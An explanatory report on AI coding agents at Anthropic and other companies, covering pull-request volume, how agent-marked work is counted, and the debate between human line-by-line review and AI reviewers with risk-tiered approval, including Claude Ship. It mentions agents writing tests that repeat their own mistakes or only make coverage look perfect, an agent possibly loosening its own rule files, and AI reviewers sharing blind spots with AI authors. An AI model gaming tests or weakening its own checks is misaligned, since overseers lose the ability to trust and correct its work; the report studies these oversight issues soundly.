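Some people at Anthropic have AI agents write all their pull requests. LeadDev's *'Infinite agent code' is coming to break your monorepos* (2026) reports that Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said in early 2026 that it had written all his recent contributions. He was producing around 250 pull requests a month, compared with an average of 12 in some studies. At that rate, one person who delegates everything adds as many pull requests to a company's total as about 20 average developers.

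The strongest evidence of volume at Anthropic is in GitLab's *Scaling Git for the agentic software factory* (2026), which reports that the company merged about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September. For comparison, Sadowski and colleagues studied nine million reviewed changes at Google from 2014 to 2016, or roughly 9,500 a day.

Anthropic says source control became its biggest development bottleneck, so it built Scion to replace Git, the standard system for storing code and its history. The history of Anthropic's main branch alone took up almost 100 GB, and automated tests fetched the code about 25 million times a day, according to passages from its announcement quoted on the blog Second Thoughts. A team of seven built Scion, along with a new code review tool and about half a dozen related systems, and moved the whole company over in five months. Claude wrote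 most of the code. The team looked at every change, but focused more on its purpose than on reading it line by line.

A company might exaggerate a percentage in a blog post, but it is unlikely to replace its source control system for show. The number of merges isn't evidence of who wrote the changes or how big they were, and agents can split work into many small pieces. But the timing points to agents, because hiring could not plausibly have multiplied merges by twelve in four months. @IT's *1年以内に他社も「もうGitは限界」 1日3万マージに激増のAnthropicが明かす「AIエージェント規模」開発インフラ構築の裏側* reports that work on Scion began around the time Claude Tag and a powerful new model, Claude Mythos Preview, became available inside the company. Anthropic says that both made Scion more necessary.

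Other companies are far from this. GitLab, which sells source control and hosts code for many businesses, says its customers pushed 50% more code changes to its service over the past year. At that pace, a twelvefold rise would take about six years. Anthropic acknowledges in Mynavi News' *AIによるコード生成急増でGitが限界に？* (2026) that it uses far more AI than other companies could realistically pay for, but it still expects them to run into Git's limits within 6 to 12 months. That may be right for a few very large users of agents, but GitLab's figure makes it hard to believe for most companies.

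### What Anthropic's engineers said in 2025

Anthropic's own staff described much more cautious habits a year earlier, when the company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them in August 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). They used Claude in 59% of their daily work on average, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0% to 20% of their work to it. Engineers mostly handed over tasks that were dull, low-stakes or easy to check, and kept design decisions for themselves.

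The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that delegation went from under 20% to 80% in a year. The survey covered work, including design and planning, whereas Clinton's 80% is a share of code. Anthropic also notes that respondents interpreted "fully delegate" differently. Some took it to mean tasks that needed no checking, and others tasks that needed only light oversight. An engineer who checked every diff could have answered "0–20%" even if Claude wrote all of their code. At least one interviewee in 2025 was already using Claude Code "for all my coding".

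There was also a real change in how closely people supervise the work. In the 2025 data, Claude Code took about 20 actions before it needed a person's input, up from about 10 six months before. Wu recalled reading every permission request very carefully when Claude Code first came out, and often refusing. By July 2026, she said, the newest model could build many features from a single instruction, and Claude Tag could start on bug fixes that nobody had individually assigned to it. The merge counts are consistent with her account. Anthropic's earlier adoption of Claude Code across its engineering teams coincided with a 67% rise in merged pull requests per engineer per day, much smaller than the twelvefold rise in total merges in the summer of 2026.

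The share of code that Claude writes doesn't measure how much work Anthropic's engineers delegate without checking. Anthropic could measure that by asking them the 2025 question again.

### How researchers count agent-marked pull requests

Company repositories are mostly private, so outsiders can't check any of the figures above. They can count marks on public GitHub. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), the December edition of an index that tracks 22 coding agents, relies on several kinds:

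- Some agents, including Copilot's, Devin and Jules (Google's), work through an account or workflow of their own, so anyone can count their pull requests exactly.
- Claude Code adds a line or a standard phrase that credits it. Researchers search for the text and estimate the total.
- Codex doesn't sign its work. Amplifying infers the number of pull requests from traces left by OpenAI's cloud service.

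Agents leave no mark on some of the work they do on developers' own computers, including most use of Google's Gemini CLI and most editing in Cursor, an AI code editor. Claude Code's marks can also disappear when a developer squashes a branch, which combines its commits into one before merging. Amplifying therefore calls its counts floors, meaning the true numbers are at least as high.

These counts are minimums for pull requests that involved an agent, but the number written entirely by agents may be lower. A developer can write most of a change herself, let Claude Code fix the tests, and end up with a co-author line that marks the pull request as the agent's. The counts can also grow because signing practices change. Cursor signed almost no commits before February 2026, then about a million a month through the spring, after it introduced a new attribution feature.

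AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) applied the co-author method to a million repositories that the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, lists as critical. Agents co-authored 2% of pull requests in these repositories in October 2025 and 10% in May 2026. The repositories include code that a lot of other software depends on, so the result doesn't come mainly from hobby projects, although the definition of "critical" must be broad to cover a million repositories.

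Pull requests without an agent's mark also rose, from around 300,000 to 400,000 in a few months, then fell for two months in a row. AI World counts these as human-authored, but they would include any unmarked changes written by agents, so its split understates the agents' share. The 10% figure is also probably out of date, because Amplifying counted more than three times as many Claude Code pull requests in October as in August.

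### Why Amplifying gives both 17.8% and 30.1%

Amplifying has two figures for agents' share of public pull requests. One comes from a sample of the 1,990 most recent pull requests on GitHub in late November 2026. The other, from Amplifying's *Languages*, covers all of October, but only repositories whose main programming language is one of 32.

| | Late November sample | October, 32 languages |
|---|---|---|
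| Pull requests covered | 1,990 | About 30 million |
| Claude Code | 16.9% | 23.5% |
| All other agents | 0.9% | 6.6% |
| Total with an agent's mark | 17.8% | 30.1% |

A random sample of 1,990 would be off by only about two percentage points by chance, so chance can't explain a 12-point gap. About half of the gap comes from Claude Code and half from the other agents, and the two halves seem to have different causes.

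For Claude Code, the likely cause is that the October figure leaves out some repositories. Claude Code marked about 1.9 million pull requests in the week of 23 November, and Amplifying puts its share of all public pull requests at about 17.5% on a day shortly afterwards. Together, these figures imply around 11 million pull requests a week on public GitHub. The October count is equivalent to fewer than 7 million a week, yet it seems to include nearly all of Claude Code's. The other 4 million or so would then be in repositories that mainly hold documentation, data or settings, or that use rarer languages, and few of those pull requests would carry Claude Code's mark. This calculation is rough because it mixes two months and relies on an estimate.

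The counting method makes more difference for the other agents. Amplifying says its sample uses exact counts, whereas its October figure for Codex, which makes up 4.4 of the 6.6 points, is an estimate. The sample probably misses most of Codex's work. Adding Amplifying's weekly estimates for the other agents to Claude Code's would put the agents' combined share of all public pull requests a little above 20%.

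The October figure is better for software development because it leaves out most pull requests that aren't about code. It varies by language, from 42.6% in Swift repositories and 34% in TypeScript to 16.8% in Java and 15.1% in Erlang. Go is below average at 24.2%, even though Go developers were among the heaviest users of agents in JetBrains' survey. Professional Go developers may do most of their work in private repositories, or use their agents in ways that leave no mark.

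Public GitHub also differs from an ordinary workplace. Of the sampled agent work that Amplifying could classify by industry, 36% was in AI projects.

### Errors in the index

Some of Amplifying's series broke in November. Jules produced about 110,000 marked pull requests in October, or roughly 25,000 a week, and then 9 in the week of 23 November. Copilot's agent fell from about 12,000 a week to 170. Amplifying says Copilot's decline is real, but describes it as a halving since December, when the agent had 45,000 a week. A drop from 45,000 to 170 is more than 99%. Amplifying also still calls Jules a "quiet riser". A renamed account or a failed search is much more likely than two large companies' agents vanishing within a month. Codex also briefly seemed to disappear in November 2025, when one of the signals for it stopped working.

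The text contradicts the tables elsewhere too. It says Codex is flat at 135,000 to 155,000 pull requests a week, but the table shows 286,000. It calls Claude Code's rise from 18,800 a week in December 2025 to 1.9 million "about a 20x climb in six months", when it is a hundredfold rise in under a year. It also says Claude Code leads Codex by 2.7 to 1, but the ratio in the table is nearly 7 to 1.

Amplifying seems to have written the sentences with these errors around June, when Claude Code was at about 380,000 a week, and later inserted new numbers without changing the words around them. Twenty times 18,800 is about 380,000, and so is 2.7 times the middle of the old Codex range. That wouldn't explain why the index lists a total of 4.2 million pull requests for Claude Code but 7 million in October alone. The total must be out of date or use a different definition.

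The broken series barely affect the overall shares, because Jules and Copilot's agent together accounted for only 0.6% of pull requests in October. The totals depend almost entirely on Claude Code, which Amplifying counts by searching for a phrase. If Anthropic changed that phrase, or more developers switched it off, the agents' measured share of public GitHub could fall by more than half even if agents wrote as much code as before.

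## The view that a person should read every change before it ships

The Linux kernel, LLVM and Rust have written rules requiring a person to read AI-generated code before it is merged. Many individual engineers hold themselves to the same standard. They argue that well-presented code can have hidden faults, that a team has to understand its system to repair it, that a person has to answer for each change, and that unread code takes up other people's time.

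### Who requires it

The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* document makes whoever submits a change responsible for reviewing all the AI-generated code in it. The submitter must also add a "Signed-off-by" line to certify that they have the right to contribute the code. AI agents may not add this line. The document shipped with Linux 7.0, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*.

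LLVM is a collection of compiler tools that many programming languages depend on. Under its policy, contributors must read and review everything an AI tool generated before asking anyone else to look at it, and they should be able to answer questions about it. The policy also bans agents that act in the project's spaces without human approval, except for one bot that maintains build files. Kleckner (2026) was still discussing the policy's text with other developers in January, in *Strengthen our quality standards and connect AI contribution policy to it*.

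Five teams that work on the Rust programming language adopted stricter rules in the summer of 2026. The Rust Project's *LLM Usage Policy* allows AI-created changes to the main repository only as an experiment. The author must find a willing reviewer before opening the pull request, and both must commit to "fully understanding the code". An AI review can advise them but can't replace a human one. The project's *Writing LLM-created code* tells authors to reread the whole diff, not just their conversation with the agent.

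Some companies have similar principles. Oxide, which builds server computers, holds employees responsible for whatever they produce with AI and keeps human judgement "firmly in the loop". Red Hat's *ai code paradox moving fast without breaking security* makes the developer who submits AI-generated code responsible for its quality and security, and keeps code review.

Among individual engineers, Contieri states the rule most literally in *AI Coding Tip 006*, telling developers to read every line, understand it and challenge it if necessary. In *When I reject AI code even if it works*, Brasil (2026) wants required human review alongside AI review. Brasil rejects working code when the diff is bigger than the problem, or when "I can't explain the approach in my own words."

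### Faults in code that looks right

A polished, well-tested pull request used to show that someone had put time and thought into it. Nelson (2026), who wrote the Rust policy, says in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* that this is no longer true. The author may not understand the code, and if an agent acted alone, there is no author to ask.

Tests are a weaker safeguard when the agent that wrote the code also writes them. If an agent misreads the request for a date filter and uses the order date instead of the payment date, it will probably write a test that expects order dates. The test passes because it contains the same mistake. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people who review pull requests. One no longer just skimmed generated tests because, the reviewer said, AI writes large numbers of them that often check nothing of substance while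 "making coverage look perfect".

But the polish that makes reading AI-written code necessary also makes reading less effective. Practitioners repeatedly reported, in the writing that Agarwal and colleagues analysed, that reviewers relax when they see tidy code and approve it sooner. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* (2026) adds that a reviewer scanning a pull request has little chance of spotting many of the faults that appear only under real use. This argument therefore supports slow, suspicious reading much more than a rule that only requires someone to open the diff.

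### Knowing the system well enough to repair it

In *Thoughts on slowing the fuck down*, Mario Zechner (2026), an independent developer, says he thinks the worst damage comes from small mistakes that pile up. People make such mistakes too, he concedes, but they write slowly and clean up the code when it becomes painful to work with. Agents can duplicate functions and add needless layers at a far higher rate, and a developer who doesn't read the code won't notice. Eventually the team needs a new feature that the design can't accommodate. Zechner doubts that agents can fix the problem then, because in a large codebase they fail to find all the code that needs changing. Agents have improved since he wrote this in March 2026, so this last claim is the most likely to be out of date.

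Willison (2026) agreed with the diagnosis, writing that changes a team would once have considered over weeks now land within hours. In *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, Osmani (2026) raised a more practical worry, that the engineer on call has little hope of debugging code at 2 a.m. if its author can't explain why it works.

Agarwal and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University have laid out this reasoning in the most detail. They collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads about code review, and had an AI model label the claims in a random sample of 3,100 from 2025 and 2026. They then built a causal theory by hand from those labels. It has 26 constructs, which are factors such as how closely reviewers read, and 67 relationships, each a claim that one factor affects another. The theory gives a direction for 64 of the relationships, but the other three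 are contested, including whether fully automated review makes code better or worse.

In the theory, the loss of understanding feeds on itself:

1. Agents produce more code, so each reviewer has more to get through.
2. Reviewers read each change less closely.
3. They don't form a mental picture of how the code works. The researchers call the accumulated gap comprehension debt.
4. When the next change to that code arrives, they are less able to judge it, and the code is also harder to maintain.

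Reviewers' general skill declines too, because shallow reviews teach them little and they spend less time writing code. According to the theory, comprehension debt also grows when people check only the purpose and design of a change, even if they pay close attention, because nobody learns the details.

The theory summarizes what practitioners argue, and the researchers don't test any of it. They call it "proposed" and note that their sources overrepresent vocal early adopters and include vendors' advocacy. A claim that appears in hundreds of blog posts may still be wrong. The steps are plausible, though, and the first two match what reviewers say about themselves. In the researchers' own GitHub data, the share of agent-written changes merged with no human review fell between mid-2025 and early 2026, which doesn't fit a simple decline in review.

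The team behind Claude Code rejects the premise. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude writes roughly 90% of the tool's code and that, according to the team, nobody keeps a complete mental model of it. That is probably true of any large system, but in older systems somebody usually knew each part. The disagreement is over whether an engineer with an agent's help can learn an unfamiliar part fast enough once it breaks, and neither side has published a good measurement of that.

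### Someone to answer for a change

Osmani quotes a line from old IBM training material: "A computer can never be held accountable." The kernel's sign-off rule applies this principle, and under Rust's policy, contributors can't blame an AI model for what they submit.

Accountability alone doesn't require reading. A manager answers for work she has never looked at, and a developer could sign off an unread change and accept the consequences. Supporters of reading must also argue that a promise to stand behind code means little from someone who doesn't know what the code does. One reviewer in Rahman and colleagues' survey asks submitters to confirm that they understand the change and will maintain it. Many developers already fall short of that. TechRadar's *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* reports that 81% of teams in a vendor's survey had merged AI code they didn't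 fully understand.

### The cost to maintainers and users

LLVM calls an unreviewed AI submission an "extractive contribution" because it makes maintainers do design and review work. Under LLVM's policy, the project should gain more from a change than its reviewers spend on checking it. Someone who submits a thousand lines without reading them saves time by leaving the reading to maintainers. Nelson describes contributors who paste a reviewer's questions into an AI model and reply with its answers, and points out that the reviewers could have asked the model themselves.

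A contribution can be too large to review. Osmani recounts how the maintainers of OCaml, another programming language, rejected an AI-generated pull request of 13,000 lines. Nobody had time to review it, though the code wasn't necessarily bad.

Of these arguments, this is the most convincing for open-source projects, where strangers submit the code and volunteers have to fix the problems it causes. It is weaker inside a company, where the team that saves time by not reading the code also does the repairs. Even there, mistakes can harm users, who had no say in whether anyone read the code. Zechner gives the example of a release that deletes their data.

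### How reviewers decide what deserves their time

Rahman and colleagues' survey shows how reviewers apply these concerns. They analysed answers from 239 people in 31 countries, 78% of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-authored pull requests. The researchers found about 3,900 email addresses through GitHub and Apache projects and also advertised on LinkedIn. At most about 6% of the people invited by email are in the sample, and people annoyed by AI submissions may have been more likely to respond.

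Few respondents treated AI authorship as a reason to reject a change, but only 19% said they applied the same criteria for starting a review whoever wrote it. Before starting a detailed review of an AI-authored pull request, 67% wanted the tests or other automated checks to pass, 57% wanted a clear description, and 42% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. The most common reason to postpone or skip a review was a vague, generic AI-written description (65%). Missing tests for changed behavior and very large changes that the author hadn't broken up came next, at 51% each.

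The survey also asked how likely respondents were to accept a change without further explanation, assuming that the automated checks had passed:

| Type of change | Likely to accept if human-authored | Likely to accept if AI-authored |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86% | 74% |
| Documentation | 85% | 67% |
| Added tests | 79% | 62% |
| Restructuring with no change in behavior | 52% | 20% |
| Performance | 23% | 12% |
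| Concurrency (code that runs in parallel) | 12% | 11% |
| Complex new features | 12% | 8% |
| Login and security code | 8% | 5% |

The biggest drop is for restructuring, where the author claims that the program still behaves exactly as before. Tests can only partly confirm this, so the reviewer has to trust the author's understanding. For security code, reviewers wanted an explanation from everyone.

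The table probably overstates the effect of AI authorship, because the question about AI always came second and asked specifically about a human explanation. The answers show that most reviewers don't want the same scrutiny for every change. Three quarters would probably accept an AI-written cleanup without asking a question. But the answers don't show whether reviewers want to read every line, since a person can accept a change without an explanation and still read it.

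### People read no faster than before

The main objection to the rule is that agents write code faster than people can read it. Zechner writes of agents producing 20,000 lines in a few hours. At an assumed 400 lines an hour, a careful reader would need 50 hours, more than a working week. Saoud Khalifah, who runs a company that sells AI verification, says in IT Brew's *Why developer review requires a hybrid strategy* that reviewing such changes by hand takes weeks, so "you just negated the productivity gain."

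Osmani's later article describes teams that still have the rule but lack the time to follow it. They never decided to stop reviewing, but there was more code than they could review, and merging unread code became normal. In *Code review is theater now*, a post on the blog of a company that sells deployment software, Bristowe quotes the software-delivery writer Jez Humble joking that everyone should "keep pretending that humans are actually reviewing all that agent-generated code."

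Depierre (2026), in *Reviewing AI Code Is Not A Viable Argument*, also rejects review as the remedy for AI's mistakes, but doubts that the tools help anyone write code better or faster. If people can't review the output, a team can either ship it unread or generate less of it. Those who think a person should read every change mostly choose to generate less.

One of their methods is to split the work. Osmani recommends small, self-contained changes, and a respondent in Rahman and colleagues' survey now asks for large generated rewrites in stages. This makes each piece easier to follow but doesn't reduce the total number of lines to read. Bristowe adds that someone can read every small diff and still miss that the whole change is a bad idea. Fixed size limits are also hard to agree on. The first draft of LLVM's policy limited newcomers to 150 lines of code, excluding tests, according to It's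 FOSS, but the final policy leaves the judgement to maintainers.

Other rules limit the volume of AI-written pull requests. Of the 171 usable suggestions for team rules in Rahman and colleagues' survey, 30 involved controls on volume, such as a limit on how many AI-authored pull requests one contributor can have open. Rust has a "circuit breaker". If more than half of the pull requests merged in a six-week window are AI-created, the project stops merging new ones for at least ten days and until the share falls below half. These rules protect reviewers, but they also delay good fixes, and a newcomer who knows nobody may never find the willing reviewer that Rust requires. A limit like Rust's would hardly be workable at Anthropic, where Claude writes about 80% of merged code.

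Zechner's solution is for developers to slow down, generating no more code each day than they can review and writing the architecture by hand. Zechner acknowledges the tradeoff: "You'll build fewer features, but the right ones." Teams that do this will almost certainly build fewer features. Whether they will build the right ones is less certain, since a team short of time may just as easily drop a feature that its users needed.

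How much a project loses by slowing down depends on what it lacks. Rust's main repository had 1,281 open pull requests in August 2026, so it was already short of reviewers, and producing code faster would mainly have lengthened the queue. A company with many customer requests and few developers loses much more. Richardson (2026), in *Speed limits, GenAI coding agents and Autobahns*, therefore applies the rule selectively. A team can require one of its members to understand a change before it merges, but Richardson would set a different pace for each module, slow for the core business logic and much faster for prototypes and the routine code that connects systems.

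## The view that machines should read the lines and people should judge intent and risk

Richardson's selective rule still requires someone on the team to understand the important modules. Many companies now go further by having AI reviewers read every change and software estimate how much harm it could do, so a person has to look only when the possible harm is large enough. People also decide what the software should do.

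The best-documented case is the Anthropic team that builds Claude Code. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes the team's process as of 15 October. Osmani, one of Wang's two co-authors, had earlier worried about engineers having to debug code that its author can't explain. The three call "did a human read the code?" an "imprecise proxy" for what could go wrong with a change and which check, automated or human, should catch it.

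People who hold this view face the same shortage of reading time as those who want every line read, but they would cut the human reading and keep the output. They can also argue that human reviewers often had little to say. ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’* reports that 16% of Anthropic's pull requests received substantive review comments before the company introduced its AI reviewer, and 54% did afterwards. Anthropic said its engineers marked fewer than 1% of the AI's findings as incorrect, though a correct comment can still be trivial.

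People keep the work that needs expertise or authority. In *Running an AI-native engineering org*, Fung (2026), who directs engineering for Claude Code, wants lawyers to judge legal risk, specialists to review security-sensitive code, and product managers and designers to judge taste. Willison noted in July that the Claude Code team still reviewed critical changes by hand and increasingly left the product's "outer layers" to automated review.

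### How a change reaches users

Suppose the date filter for the sales page went through the Claude Code team's process. Most of the checking would happen before a pull request existed. The developer would give Claude checks it can run, such as tests, a build or a comparison with a screenshot of the intended design, and ask to see the output. A second agent, which hasn't seen the conversation in which the first agent wrote the code, would then read the diff. It might flag that the filter treats 31 March as ending at midnight that morning, a choice the first agent had no reason to question.

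Many team members also use shared instructions to have Claude look for bugs, simplify the diff or test the feature from start to finish, according to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」*, a Japanese summary of the team's account. Cherny, Claude Code's creator, estimates that letting Claude verify its own work makes the result two to three times better.

Opening the pull request starts three more sets of checks:

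1. The required automated checks cover code style, data types, tests on every platform, the build and the packaging. Any failure blocks the merge.
2. Several AI agents look for bugs in parallel. They compare the diff with the rest of the repository and with the purpose stated in the pull request. Other agents vote on each finding, and Claude posts only those that enough of them support. It leaves out remarks about style alone, ranks the rest by severity, and labels any bug that was there before the change.
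3. A separate AI review looks for security problems.

A finding from either AI review blocks the merge until the author fixes it or closes the thread with a reason.

A classifier, which is an AI model that sorts changes into categories, then reads the change and assigns its risk tier. @IT gives these examples:

| Tier | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal-only features, additions behind a feature flag | None, if the automated reviews and security checks pass |
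| Medium | Ordinary product changes, and sensitive areas such as caching, the automatic updater and the system prompt | One |
| High | The riskiest code, and a few kinds of change that always need two people | Two |

A second classifier can flag a change for human review even when its tier doesn't require it. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) points out that some files, including those for billing and the automated checks themselves, always need human review regardless of the classifiers' results. An agent's approval never counts as human approval.

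Once the change is approved, it enters a merge queue, which reruns the checks on the latest shared code with the change added. This catches changes that work alone but break something together. New behavior usually starts behind a feature flag, a switch that can turn it on or off without a new release. Anthropic's employees get the new behavior first, then customers on the "latest" version, and later those on the "stable" one.

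The author and an on-call engineer watch for trouble after the release, and they can switch off the flag, fix the fault or revert the change. When something breaks, the team asks which layer should have caught it. The design allows for every layer missing some faults, so its safety depends largely on noticing damage early and undoing it quickly. That works well for a broken button but less well for deleted data or a leaked password, because switching off the flag doesn't restore the data or make the password secret again.

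### At most one person, who may be the author

The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, without a rise in reverts or incidents. It tracks how many people approve each pull request, how many comments they leave, and how long the change waits for them. If reverts or incidents rose, Wang and colleagues write, the team would only have moved human time from reviewing to repairing.

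Taken literally, this goal gives up independent review for most changes, because a developer who directs an agent and then asks a colleague to approve the result has already involved two people. By contrast, GitHub doesn't let the developer who requested a pull request from Copilot, its own agent, give the required approval.

The goal also affects who judges intent. The date filter is an internal feature, so it would probably land in the low tier, where only the developer would have to look at it. AI reviewers could well catch the missing last day of the month. But if the instruction never said whether "date" meant the order date or the payment date, they would have no stated purpose to check the choice against. The risk tier measures only how much damage a change could do, and a harmless change can still be wrong. If the developer doesn't notice the mistake, the sales managers will find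 it when they use the filter.

*The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, Anthropic's advice to customers, addresses this by having people make the judgement before the code exists. In its process, whoever wants a feature writes down the problem, the constraints and any open questions with Claude's help. A product owner reviews Claude's resulting specification, and an engineer approves a plan before Claude edits any files. AI reviewers later compare the diff with the plan. For the date filter, the open questions would ideally include "which date?", and a sales manager could answer that in a few words without seeing any code.

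The Claude Code team seems to work less formally. Fung says its planning has shifted from design documents toward prototypes and discussions in pull requests. That suits a team that uses its own product all day and quickly notices when a feature is wrong. A team building software for insurance clerks would benefit less from copying the light human review unless it also wrote down what the clerks need.

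### More than twice the merges, and a smaller share reverted

From June to September 2026, the number of pull requests merged into Claude Code's codebase more than doubled, while the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. If skipping human review had let through a lot of obviously broken code, that share should have risen. The drop is a good sign, and few teams have published anything comparable.

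The share of changes reverted is the fairer measure of the process, but users experience the total number of reverts, which may not have fallen. Suppose the team merged 1,000 changes in June and reverted 5% of them, or 50. If merges exactly doubled by September and the share reverted fell by exactly 40%, the team would have reverted 3% of 2,000 changes, or 60. The real figures are "more than" double and "more than" 40%, so the total could have risen or fallen.

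The result also can't show that the review process caused the improvement, because there was no comparison group, such as a similar team that kept human review for everything. The team was adjusting the AI reviewer's prompts, tools and models during this time, and better models would also write better code. If agents split work into smaller pull requests, each one would be less likely to need reverting, so the share of pull requests reverted would fall even if the product broke just as often.

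The team can also deal with a bad change by turning off a feature flag or merging a fix on top, and neither necessarily counts as a revert. A team that puts more of its changes behind flags would probably report fewer reverts even if it made just as many mistakes. When the team published its account, problems had had about four months to appear in changes from June, but only a few weeks in those from September. This makes September look better unless the team counts reverts within a fixed period after each merge.

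Slow damage is even harder to measure this way. Nobody reverts the duplicated functions and needless layers that Zechner complains about, because no single change breaks anything. Such code would make features take longer to add next year, which neither four months of reverts nor a low incident rate can reveal.

### Fifty rounds of review in one night

The team acknowledges that one pull request went through more than 50 rounds of automated review and repair overnight. When the engineers traced the code that the reviewer kept flagging, they found that about 59% of it had been there since the first review, so the reviewer was finding a few more old problems each time.

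This wasted computing, and it would have been expensive for a customer. Anthropic quoted $15 to $25 per review in March, so fifty full reviews would have cost $750 to $1,250. The 59% is more worrying. If the later findings were real, the first review missed most of them, and a low-risk change that passes its first review may have similar faults that nobody finds. The other 41% were presumably in code that had changed since the first review, which suggests that some of the repairs introduced new problems.

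An agent as author makes such loops more likely. A human developer ignores a fussy comment, but an agent acts on all of them, and every edit starts another round. The team changed its rules for repeat reviews, and the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink, according to paddo. @IT gives the effect on internal pull requests:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Passed after one round of review and repair | 65% | 78% |
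| Needed five or more rounds | 8.9% | 1.5% |
| Average number of reviews before passing | 2.08 | 1.32 |

A reviewer that stopped looking for bugs would produce the same improvement. To guard against this, the team keeps a test set of pull requests that caused incidents or had to be reverted. The team runs the reviewer on this set every day and whenever it changes the prompts, tools or model. Catching bugs officially takes priority over reducing rounds. The test set can contain only faults that somebody eventually noticed, so the team can't learn much from it about the ones that everyone missed.

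The Claude Code team also has no automatic way to tighten its approval rules when reverts or incidents rise. Its engineers want such a circuit breaker before they let more changes merge without a person's approval. Rust's circuit breaker responds to the share of pull requests written by AI, whether or not they cause harm. Reverts and incidents are a better trigger, but they appear only after a bad change has merged.

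### Claude reviewing Claude

Paddo, an independent developer who uses many of the same layers, objects to Claude doing all the AI reviewing as well as writing nearly all the code. Votes from five copies of a model aren't independent, because the copies share the same blind spots. Paddo looked at 51 cases in which another company's model reviewed a change after Claude did. The second model found a serious bug in 29 of them. Twelve of those came from one large pull request, and some of the code had changed between the two reviews, so paddo calls the numbers "a signal, not a benchmark".

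A second Claude with a fresh context doesn't see the first one's reasoning, but it has the same training. If Claude tends to read "date" as the order date, the second Claude will probably find that reading natural too. Adding another company's model costs little, and GitHub now does it. In GitHub's tests, two companies' models together caught 66.2% of critical bugs, against 61.3% for the best setup with one model and the same budget (Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026)). That gain is useful, but much smaller than paddo's logs suggest.

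In *Agents Write My Code. Agents Review It. I Referee*, Danjou accepts that the agents share blind spots but relies on them anyway. He hasn't read a full diff line by line in weeks. He reasons that an author has to get everything right at once, while a reviewer only has to point out one thing worth a second look, so many unreliable reviewers can still be useful. He backs them up with automated checks that he wrote and read himself, and he takes a final look. He admits he can't prove the agents catch more than he would alone.

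### Claude Ship

Anthropic's public position on AI approval changed within eight months. When it launched its AI reviewer for customers in March 2026, it said that approving pull requests was "still a human call". In October, it still left approval to people in the customer version, but owners of Anthropic's own repositories could let low-risk changes merge on automated checks alone. On 23 November, it announced Claude Ship, which offers customers a similar option.

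Claude Ship combines three agents (Help Net Security, *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review*, 2026). Code Review looks for problems. PR Steward repairs failed checks, resolves conflicting edits and responds to comments, but can't approve or merge anything. Claude Approvals applies a policy that the team writes in plain language and keeps in the repository, approving some changes itself and sending others to a person. If the team also turns on GitHub's automatic merging, a pull request can enter the shared code without a person touching it (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes*, 2026).

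Anthropic's example of Claude Ship at work is a small documentation fix. A customer had misunderstood a page, and a product manager asked Claude Tag whether anyone was already fixing it. Claude Tag opened a pull request with a correction. Code Review found nothing that should block it, a documentation reviewer signed off, Claude Approvals passed it, and it merged that evening. Few people would object to this, but the example is little evidence of how the system handles a change that only looks routine.

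Each team can set its own policy on whether the developer who made a change counts toward the required human approvals, according to Spargo in *Anthropic launches Claude Ship to let AI agents approve code*. Two companies could therefore both require "one human approval" when only one of them has a second person look at the change.

The product has some sensible limits. Developers can start the process themselves with the /ship command, which opens the pull request and watches it for up to seven days. The command will not commit pending changes to files that set the agents' rules or appear to hold secrets (Osmani, 2026, *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*). Otherwise, an agent could loosen its own instructions during an unrelated change. Anthropic also recommends that most customers first run Claude Approvals in an observe-only mode, and warns that Claude Ship "may miss bugs,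 security vulnerabilities, or other issues".

GitHub offers a more limited version of the same idea, an option that lets its AI reviewer approve pull requests. If administrators leave the option off, GitHub still shows the AI's assessment of whether each pull request is ready to approve.

### Risk tiers at other companies

Companies that don't sell AI models have built similar systems, so the practice isn't just a way for Anthropic to sell more Claude. Rewind, which sells backup software, now lets AI approve some pull requests because people there can't read diffs as fast as agents produce them, according to North (2026) in *Review is the bottleneck now*. Customer.io, which sells marketing software, also lets AI approve some pull requests and sends riskier changes to a person. The company says in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* that it hides all but critical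 findings because developers stop reading long reviews.

Vercel, a web-hosting company, requires its classifier to quote lines from the diff and explain them before giving a risk level, so that it judges the code instead of the pull request's title. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* reports that the classifier rates 92% of security changes and 93% of changes affecting data integrity as high risk, compared with 0.4% of documentation changes. Regardless of the classifier's rating, any change to 100 or more files is treated as high risk, and changes to files with designated owners always need human review.

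Vercel prefers unnecessary reviews to missed risks, but the classifier rates a change as low risk if it finds no evidence of danger in the code. Some of the worst mistakes are omissions. If an agent adds a page without a login check, the diff contains no dangerous line to quote. A good model may still detect the missing check, but quoting the diff won't help it much.

The largest published trial comes from Meta. Adams, Banga and Bansal (2026) report that the company's system, RADAR, has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and landed more than 331,000 of them. The changes it reviewed were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. However, RADAR handles changes that a risk score has already marked as safer, so most of that difference could come from the selection. A fair test would randomly assign half of the changes with the same score to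 human reviewers. The paper also reports that RADAR cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which is impossible because a length of time can't fall by more than 100%.

Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports no reverts in a pilot of just over 100 changes, which is weaker evidence than a larger trial would provide. If 3% of such changes normally needed reverting, about one in twenty pilots of 100 changes would still have no reverts. Intercom also sells AI agents, though for customer service.

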